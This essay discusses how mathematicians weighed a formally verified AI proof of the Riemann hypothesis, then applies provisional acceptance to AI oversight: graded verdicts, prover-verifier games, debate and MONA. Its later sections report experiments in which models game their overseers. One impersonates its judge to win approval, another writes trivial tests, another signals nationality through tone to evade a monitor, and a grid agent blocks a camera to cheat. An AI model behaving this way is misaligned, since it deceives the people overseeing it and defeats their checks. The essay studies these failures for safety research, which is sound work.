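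Now suppose that a correct formal proof always passes the four checks and an incorrect one passes one time in a million. Passing multiplies the odds by a million, to about 100 to 1, so the proof has a 99% chance of being correct. The same person could therefore reasonably ignore a long prose proof from a stranger and believe a formal one, because a referee's approval is too weak to overcome such long odds, while passing a test with very few false acceptances is strong enough.

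Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, so anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test by running the checkers on it. Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It started from Alpöge's original archive, ran on computers at the University of Waterloo, and finished without errors on 21 November.

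### What the critics withheld

The checks did not explain why the theorem was true. Buzzard, whose four questions the community had used, told a reporter, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The Lean and Mathlib communities also looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. Supporters and critics therefore largely agreed that nobody yet understood the argument, but disagreed about how much this mattered.

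De Toffoli and Duede think it matters a great deal whether mathematicians can read a proof, because readers who can, in principle, go through every step themselves don't have to take someone's word for the theorem. They concede that mathematicians trust each other about work outside their own fields, but this trust depends on somebody being able to check the proof personally, which is impossible if nobody can follow it.

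Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had made a similar argument a week before the Riemann proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He describes a proof as a dialogue in which a prover tries to convince a skeptic. Lean replaces the skeptic in checking for unsupported steps. But Friedman thinks that mathematicians also question an argument to improve their own mental picture of the subject, and that a certificate does not do this for them.

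These are good reasons to want more than a certificate, but weaker reasons to treat the theorem as unproved. Someone who runs a checker relies on the people who built it, but someone who cites a long human proof usually relies on a few referees who may not have checked every line. The checker's user can at least repeat the whole check, though this doesn't explain why the theorem holds.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants research to be free from dependence on AI models and their owners, objected mainly to how the proof was produced. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association complains that no human can claim to be responsible for the proof or to understand it. It warns that AI companies now hold scientific power, which can lead to other kinds of power, and calls for democratic oversight of these companies. These objections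 would apply equally if every line of the proof were correct, so checking the proof cannot resolve them.

The objection about responsibility is only partly fair. Alpöge put his name to the proof and has promised to explain it, but he cannot personally vouch for 17 million lines. People do take responsibility for the formal statement and the checkers, though not for each step as they would in an ordinary paper. If the theorem turned out to be unproved, the fault would have to lie in the statement or the checkers.

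The Association also doubted that the proof was correct. It wrote on 20 November, before the Lean and Mathlib communities had finished their checks, that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". The checks are strong evidence that the proof is correct. They don't provide absolute certainty, since any checker or computer could conceivably fail, but ordinary proofs don't provide it either. If "full certainty" means that a person has read and understood each step, the Association was right that nobody could offer it, but this is not evidence of an error.

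Nielsen rejected the proof after mistaking an empty condition in the code for a fatal flaw. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that social media accounts with more than 100,000 followers spread the claim of a flaw, and that Nielsen repeated it after the communities had certified the proof. This false rejection persisted even though anyone with a large enough computer could test the claim, which suggests that a reliable check convinces only people who trust it or can run it.

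The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the discovery and formal verification of a proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". The Institute expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous and sees value in an unhurried evaluation. It wrote its prize rules when formal checking was far less developed, but it stands by their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

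| Who | View of the proof's correctness | What they withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mathlib communities | Full confidence | Nothing |
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Describes the proof as formally verified | The prize, for now |
| De Toffoli and Duede | Object on other grounds, though they note that formal proofs can also go wrong | The name of "proof" |
| Association for Human Mathematics | Nobody can confirm it with full certainty | Recognition as an advance in understanding |
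| Nielsen | The code does not prove the hypothesis | Any acceptance at all |

Most of these refusals are therefore about credit or the word "proof", and someone who makes them can still believe the hypothesis is true. Heegner's critics, by contrast, thought his argument was wrong.

Delaying credit may even be useful. Jaffe and Quinn wanted to reserve much of the credit for whoever made a speculative result rigorous. The Riemann proof was rigorous from the start but still has to be explained, and others would have less reason to explain it if the first prover received all the credit. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao had similarly argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion".

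### Making the proof readable

An unreadable proof can later be made readable. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a much shorter version that proves the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein's team ran six kernels on the compact edition, and all six accepted it. The original was more than 200 times as long, so most of its length was not due to the difficulty of the theorem.

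Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis on how people and machines understand programs, had suggested in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that an AI proof may have shorter equivalents that people would find easier to follow. Reusing known concepts and removing repetition would both help. This is plausible, but a shorter version is not always easier to read. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

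Letovsky also describes the complaints about incomprehensible proofs as moving the goalposts, since people tend to redefine a test of intelligence once a machine has passed it. That may be true of some critics, but mathematicians wanted proofs to provide understanding long before machines could write them. Thurston, for example, made this demand by 1994, and the Clay Institute's rules about acceptance also predate the AI proofs.

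Rubinstein has begun a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. A draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and covers only Riemann's original function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over powers of primes, together with two other estimates. The draft reduces the upper bound to 13 numbered hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them.

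As a prose proof, Rubinstein's guide is therefore incomplete, like an argument that relies on unproved conjectures. But the formal proof has already established the final result, so a reader can study the guide without worrying that the theorem will turn out to be false. The guide could still be wrong about why the theorem is true, and Lean will not find such mistakes unless someone formalizes the guide too.

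### Navier–Stokes and a mass release

In September 2026 OpenAI had released a proof about another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to De Toffoli and Duede, the announcement started a heated dispute about how much human mathematicians and AI had each contributed. Much of the reaction to the Riemann proof was also about credit. In a statement of 10 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute recognized the excitement and hoped that study of the new ideas would lead to greater understanding. In December it was still following that process.

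On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, far more than a few experts could examine closely. According to Friedman, the company's model had spent an average of three hours on each result. Friedman found it troubling that people called the problems solved on the day of the release. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error.

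Of some 400 manuscripts without Lean code, three were withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it counts only the errors that someone had found. The true error rate could be much higher, because few people had had time to read the manuscripts closely.

Lean code did not guarantee that a manuscript's main theorem had been proved either. Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems came with code, and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its code proves only a corollary of the conjecture, which is still impressive. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the manuscript.

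Buzzard describes two opposite reactions to the release. Some people would trust every manuscript that has Lean code, and so would accept about 38 main theorems that no program had checked. Others would dismiss all the code because Lean once had a serious bug and AI systems sometimes cheat, and would probably reject a great many correct results. Buzzard recommends asking the four questions of each manuscript. He expected the proofs to pass, but pointed out that nobody had yet done this for many of them.

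### A gap in a proof that people had accepted

A formal proof can also confirm a theorem that mathematicians have relied on for decades. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The theorem that classifies them has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that this proof was complete, although nobody had finished the part about one family, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished that part in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. The company Axiom Math has since announced a formal proof by its AI system, and Buzzard discusses the proof on Xena.

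Mathematicians who relied on the theorem before 2004 turned out to be right, although its proof still had a gap. A strict verifier could fairly have answered "not yet shown" until then, but refusing to use the theorem would have meant doing without a true and very useful result. One success doesn't show that such leniency is safe, though. The Italian geometers also trusted long arguments with gaps, and some of their theorems were false.

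Someone still has to check that the formal version states the theorem correctly. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

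The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. A successful proof is good evidence that the list omits no group, because if a faulty definition left off one of the sporadic groups, the statement would be false and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. But the proof is poor evidence that nothing was added to the list by mistake, because a definition that was too broad would lengthen the list and could make the theorem easier to prove.

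Similar questions would arise throughout mathematics if AI systems formalized all of it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort of this kind, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible and warn that a poor job would probably do lasting damage. For example, if a definition were wrong, every later theorem that used it would inherit the mistake and still pass the kernel.

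### What formal checking changes

A formal proof checker such as Lean's kernel tests each step by the same rules, whether the method is fashionable, forgotten or new, and regardless of the author's reputation. It would have rejected Heegner's argument until someone wrote out the missing step, then accepted it however few people had read Weber.

Familiarity with the concepts is still part of testing whether a formal statement is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis was unusually favorable because experts had agreed on a formal statement before anyone had a proof to promote. For the Hodge conjecture, someone first has to check thousands of lines of definitions, and only a specialist who already knows the concepts can do this well. A theory that introduces its own concepts would be even harder to check, since there may be no specialist to ask.

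Many claims have no formal statement. A mathematician can formalize the claim that an algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps, and a proof assistant such as Lean can then check a proof of it. The claim that a new drug is safe for most patients, however, depends on observations and on what counts as safe. Lean can verify a calculation supporting that claim, but people still have to judge whether the trial measured the right thing.

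## Provisional acceptance in the oversight of AI systems

An AI agent may propose a change to a program, or a plan for an experiment, and give reasons that its overseer cannot follow. The overseer could reject the proposal, accept it outright, or accept it provisionally, as happened with infinitesimals and the delta function.

### What carries over from mathematics

Standards of justification lag behind methods in both fields. Nobody can say how to check a type of reasoning before someone has produced it, so overseers will have no standard for the arguments of an AI system that reasons in new ways, just as mathematicians had none for Heaviside's. Independent checks can partly replace the missing justification. Heaviside compared the results of his operators with Fourier's solution, and an engineer can run an agent's rewritten program beside the old one and compare the outputs.

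But provisional acceptance is riskier with AI systems, partly because an AI may have learned to persuade. The mathematicians in Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales had apparently done their best to be right, whereas a model rewarded according to an overseer's verdict learns whatever gets a good verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

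AI systems also produce far more than people can read, and decisions about their work often cannot wait. Gauss's problem had no deadline, but a fix for a security hole may be useless in a week, so delaying a decision on it that long has the same effect as rejecting it.

The most important difference is that many claims about AI systems have neither an exact statement nor an easy, safe test. Engineers could measure the current that Heaviside predicted, but the only decisive test of a plan's safety may be to carry it out and see whether it does harm.

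### A graded rule

An overseer could use four verdicts instead of two. The rule below is a proposal, although people have tried parts of it.

| Verdict | Condition | What people may do | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Someone has shown a flaw that invalidates the argument | Submit a repaired version | Sun, on 21 proofs |
| Hold open | Nobody has shown a flaw, but the evidence is too weak to act on | Study and test the argument | Sun, for single steps but not whole proofs |
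| Accept for limited use | Independent checks agree, and people can notice and undo a mistake | Use the result within stated limits | Mathematicians and engineers, informally |
| Accept fully | A reliable check covers the exact claim | Rely on the result and build on it | Users of formal proof checkers |

A false statement or an inference that fails in a specific case counts as a flaw, but the overseer never having seen a method used before does not. Nobody may act on an argument while it is held open, so holding it open is not a mild form of acceptance. The overseer should say which step it could not confirm so that the author can respond. Sun's checker makes this easier by splitting a step that is too coarse into smaller ones and checking each separately.

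An argument should not move to a higher level of acceptance merely because nobody has found a flaw. A failed search is stronger evidence when the searcher is better at finding flaws. Suppose a critic finds 90% of the flaws that researchers plant in test arguments and never objects to a sound one. If it finds no flaw in a new argument, the odds that the argument is sound become ten times as high (1/0.1). With a critic that finds only 20% of planted flaws, the odds become only 1.25 times as high (1/0.8). These figures are too high if an AI system hides the flaws in its arguments better than researchers hide the ones they plant.

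Tests that the author neither wrote nor could predict are better evidence, and so is confirmation by a second method that shares few assumptions with the first. The AI system's record on similar claims also helps if someone has counted its failures. A second opinion from the same model adds little, because it will share most of the first one's mistakes.

Limited use needs less evidence than full acceptance only when people can undo mistakes. Suppose that, across a whole system, a faulty change does 99 units of harm and a sound one brings 1 unit of benefit. Accepting the change is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is sound is above 99%. Applying it to 1% of the system reduces the harm to 0.99 and the benefit to 0.01, so the threshold stays at 99%. If monitoring also catches failures early enough to keep the harm to 0.03, the threshold falls to 75% (0.03/0.04).

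Developers who use verdicts as rewards would also have to decide how to treat an answer whose verdict is open. They could give it a reward of 0, which would treat it as rejected, or leave it out of that round of training. In the earlier example with eight answers, the verifier wrongly rejected one of four correct answers, which got an advantage of −0.77. If the verdict had been open and the training program had left that answer out, the three accepted answers would have got +1.15 and the four wrong ones −0.87. This too is only a proposal, and a model could exploit it, because it would no longer be penalized for a wrong answer that nobody could follow.

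### An unfamiliar argument about a sorting program

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a bitonic sorter, a sorting program that suits parallel computers, as an example of efficient but unreadable code. Suppose that an AI agent installs one on a shop's website to sort lists of 16 products by price. The new code has 80 steps, each of which compares the items in two fixed positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The agent claims that the website will behave exactly as before, arguing that the code sorts all 65,536 possible lists of sixteen 0s and 1s and therefore sorts every list.

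This argument looks absurd to a reviewer who has never seen it. But the objection that "most prices are not 0 or 1" doesn't reveal a flaw, because it doesn't identify a list that the code sorts wrongly. The reviewer leaves the claim undecided and runs the new code beside the old on copies of real requests, while customers still see the old code's results.

The outputs soon differ because the new code sometimes reverses products with equal prices, which the old code left in their original order. This disproves the claim that behavior is unchanged, so the reviewer rejects it. The agent fixes the code by using each product's original position to break ties.

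The repaired code then agrees with the old code on 100,000 requests. If those are a random sample, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the two versions would differ on fewer than about 3 requests in 100,000. That is enough for limited use, because a misplaced product does little harm and the shop can switch back. It would not be enough if a misplaced product could trigger a large payment, since an agent could have hidden a fault that appears only for one rare price.

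The agent's own tests deserve less weight than these comparisons. In an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned rewards for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. In some cases every test had the same correct output, so a program could pass by always returning that output.

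The reviewer can accept the claim fully after learning why the argument works. Suppose the code sorted some list wrongly and put a larger number before a smaller one. Suppose we then replace that larger number, and everything at least as large, with 1, and everything else with 0. Each compare-and-swap step arranges the 0s and 1s just as it arranged the original numbers, so a 1 would come out before a 0. Any list that the code gets wrong therefore gives a list of 0s and 1s that it also gets wrong, so if the code sorts every list of 0s and 1s, it sorts every list.

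The argument applies only if the code does nothing except compare and swap at fixed positions. Code with a hidden line that acted only on a price of 7,301 would pass all 65,536 tests. The reviewer therefore has to check the 80 steps as well, which a short program can do. Testing every possible order of sixteen different prices instead would take about 21 trillion tests, far too many for an ordinary computer.

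This is an easy case, because the old program supplies the right answers and a short proof exists. An overseer judging whether a research plan is safe has no such answers to check against and no short proof, so the plan might remain undecided, or in limited use, indefinitely.

### Training models to write checkable answers

An overseer could also ask for arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write them. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training compute. Each round had two stages:

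1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practiced two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did.

The next verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. As a prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover was as legible as the starting model and much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a gap that the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy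 of the helpful prover at 60% and that of the other at 80%.

Encouragingly, legibility to a small model carried over to people, who had no part in the training. But the 45-second limit makes it hard to tell an obscure solution from one that is merely long. Training became unstable when the verifier had a tenth as much compute, and it produced accurate but hard-to-follow solutions when the verifier had as much compute as the prover. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people seemed to miss more of them, although that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

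Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained the solver only to give correct answers, and a translator then rewrote its solutions for the verifier without changing the final answers.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained by the ordinary method | 22.3% |

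The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the ordinary method is less certain because the ordinary method's prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have lowered its score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Splitting the work between a solver and a translator could keep training from eliminating unfamiliar methods, since the solver's arguments never have to pass the verifier. But the translator only has to preserve the answer, so it may replace the solver's argument with a different one. The overseer could then check the answer but would not see the new method or any cheating by the solver.

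*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument short enough for an AI judge can become impossibly long when translated into steps that a person can judge. A tidier layout doesn't necessarily help either. When Kenton and colleagues made their model write numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower than without this format and then fell quickly.

### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

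In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. This could let an overseer check only a small part of an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine an agent that submits a large change to a program while an opponent looks for bugs. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a call to a software library, and then to which version the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

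This works only if the opponent can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The debater supports a false answer with a plausible claim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, some of the claims are false, but the debater doesn't know which.

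Barnes and Christiano illustrate this "obfuscated arguments problem" with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. An honest debater can prove this with a test that does not reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could tell which for any X could use that ability to factor the number, which was infeasible when Barnes and Christiano wrote. They doubt that this trick would fool a judge, but they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

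Such an argument looks much like an honest one to the judge, because almost all of its steps are correct. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 50 at random. If one step is wrong, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when 5% of its steps are wrong, the judge has about a 92% chance of finding an error when it does fail. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

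A judge who followed this advice would reject many sound arguments. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of what experts know comes from experience with many cases, and the same may be true of an AI system.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the prover, the debater who makes the argument, has to find the mistake. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden an error that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any of them is unreasonable.

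"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a false argument, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to be correct. If each step is 99.9% likely to be correct, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is only 37% likely. People can rarely tell 99% from 99.9% when they judge everyday claims. An argument is much more stable if it rests on many separate tests and needs only most of them to succeed.

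If a sound argument has no stable version, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately accept these false rejections because their method cannot distinguish such arguments from unsound ones. Under the graded rule, the argument would instead stay open until someone showed a flaw. Neither approach would let anyone act on the argument, so the difference matters less than it seems.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

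The first attempt to train models by this method failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about long reading passages. The copies learned to exploit weaknesses or stopped exchanging useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, and not just to the size of the model. But they trained for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models trained for longer.

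A simpler type of debate has had more success. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it when the judge rejected the solution. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while rewards based on the true answers gave 77.3%. It was more useful for keeping accuracy near its peak as training went on, since accuracy fell without it. This matters for tasks without known answers, where developers cannot tell when to stop training.

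An adversarial overseer can also cause false rejections, as the critic did. When it could write at any length, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The solver was right on most problems at the start, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The critic still raised quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early on but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for agreeing.

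In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend using a critic that may lie, because developers keep only the solver after training and want its solutions to withstand the strongest possible criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call the training method conservative because it requires an "overwhelmingly convincing" solution. This requirement might disadvantage solutions that use unfamiliar approaches, which are harder to make convincing, but the experiment measured only whether final answers were right.

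Talking a judge out of a false rejection is not easy either. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not the solution was correct. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent.

When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver give a rebuttal raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had achieved without one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from rebuttals among debaters that had not trained for debate. Rebuttals may therefore help mainly when a weak judge faces a critic that has learned to mislead it.

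### Rejecting some good strategies on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues go further and give up every strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that come later. If an agent disables a sensor and then exploits this to get reward, training reinforces both steps. Under their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), each action receives only its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, so an agent gains nothing by preparing a trick whose purpose the overseer doesn't see.

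They compared the two methods in three settings. In the programming task, ordinary training earned higher rewards, but MONA's programs did better on hidden tests. In the loan task, a model first rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

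In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural-network agents and adds a test in which a trained model replaces the perfect overseer.

| Training | Agent cheated | Agent did the task as intended |
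|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a trained overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' data, with about a million training steps. Heath's best run had only 1,536 steps, so its low success rate may mostly reflect short training. The run is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

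Farquhar and colleagues use a 2016 game of Go to illustrate what MONA gives up. AlphaGo's "Move 37" looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. The paper's experiments don't measure this loss, because none of the three tasks had a good strategy that the overseer could not understand.

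An overseer can reduce the loss by approving more. The safest option is to approve only steps the overseer would know how to build on. The overseer could also approve any step that looks useful, or ask a research team or a prediction market to judge it. Each of these alternatives admits more unfamiliar strategies but also more ways to cheat. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how the loan decisions turned out, the hidden signals returned. This is a problem for provisional acceptance, because good results in limited use are also outcomes. Such results are safer to use as evidence for deciding whether to deploy a finished system than as rewards for training one.

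Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak and too limited in use to justify its drawbacks. AI systems have since become much more capable, so that advice may no longer hold.

### When people go around the overseer

In mathematics, false rejections did limited harm partly because people could ignore the critics. When people ignore an AI overseer, they also lose its protection against false acceptances. An overseer that rejects too much may therefore make a system less safe by leading people to ignore it.

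In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 100 changes, 90 sound and 10 faulty. A strict overseer accepts one faulty change and rejects 36 sound ones. A more lenient overseer accepts three faulty changes and rejects nine sound ones. The strict overseer is safer if everyone obeys it. But if impatient staff install 30% of the changes it rejects, without regard to quality, they will add 2.7 faulty changes on average, for a total of 3.7. If staff would always obey the lenient overseer, the strict one is more dangerous once they install more than about 22% of the changes it rejects.

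Competition could have a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Debate also makes training less efficient, since Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and spend about half of each training batch on the critic. A developer who accepts these drawbacks could lose customers to one who doesn't, and the safer method would then be used in fewer systems. None of these experiments tested this argument. It also applies to any safeguard with similar drawbacks, and it would be weaker if every developer had to follow the same rules.

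Limited use could relieve some of the pressure, because staff who may try a change on a small scale have less reason to install it secretly. It cannot help when a single mistake would be irreversible. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers may need MONA sooner where they cannot tolerate even rare, well-disguised failures. In such cases, a high rate of false rejection may be acceptable, provided the overseer can block the action. A developer could check whether people are bypassing the overseer by comparing the changes that reached the system with those the overseer approved.
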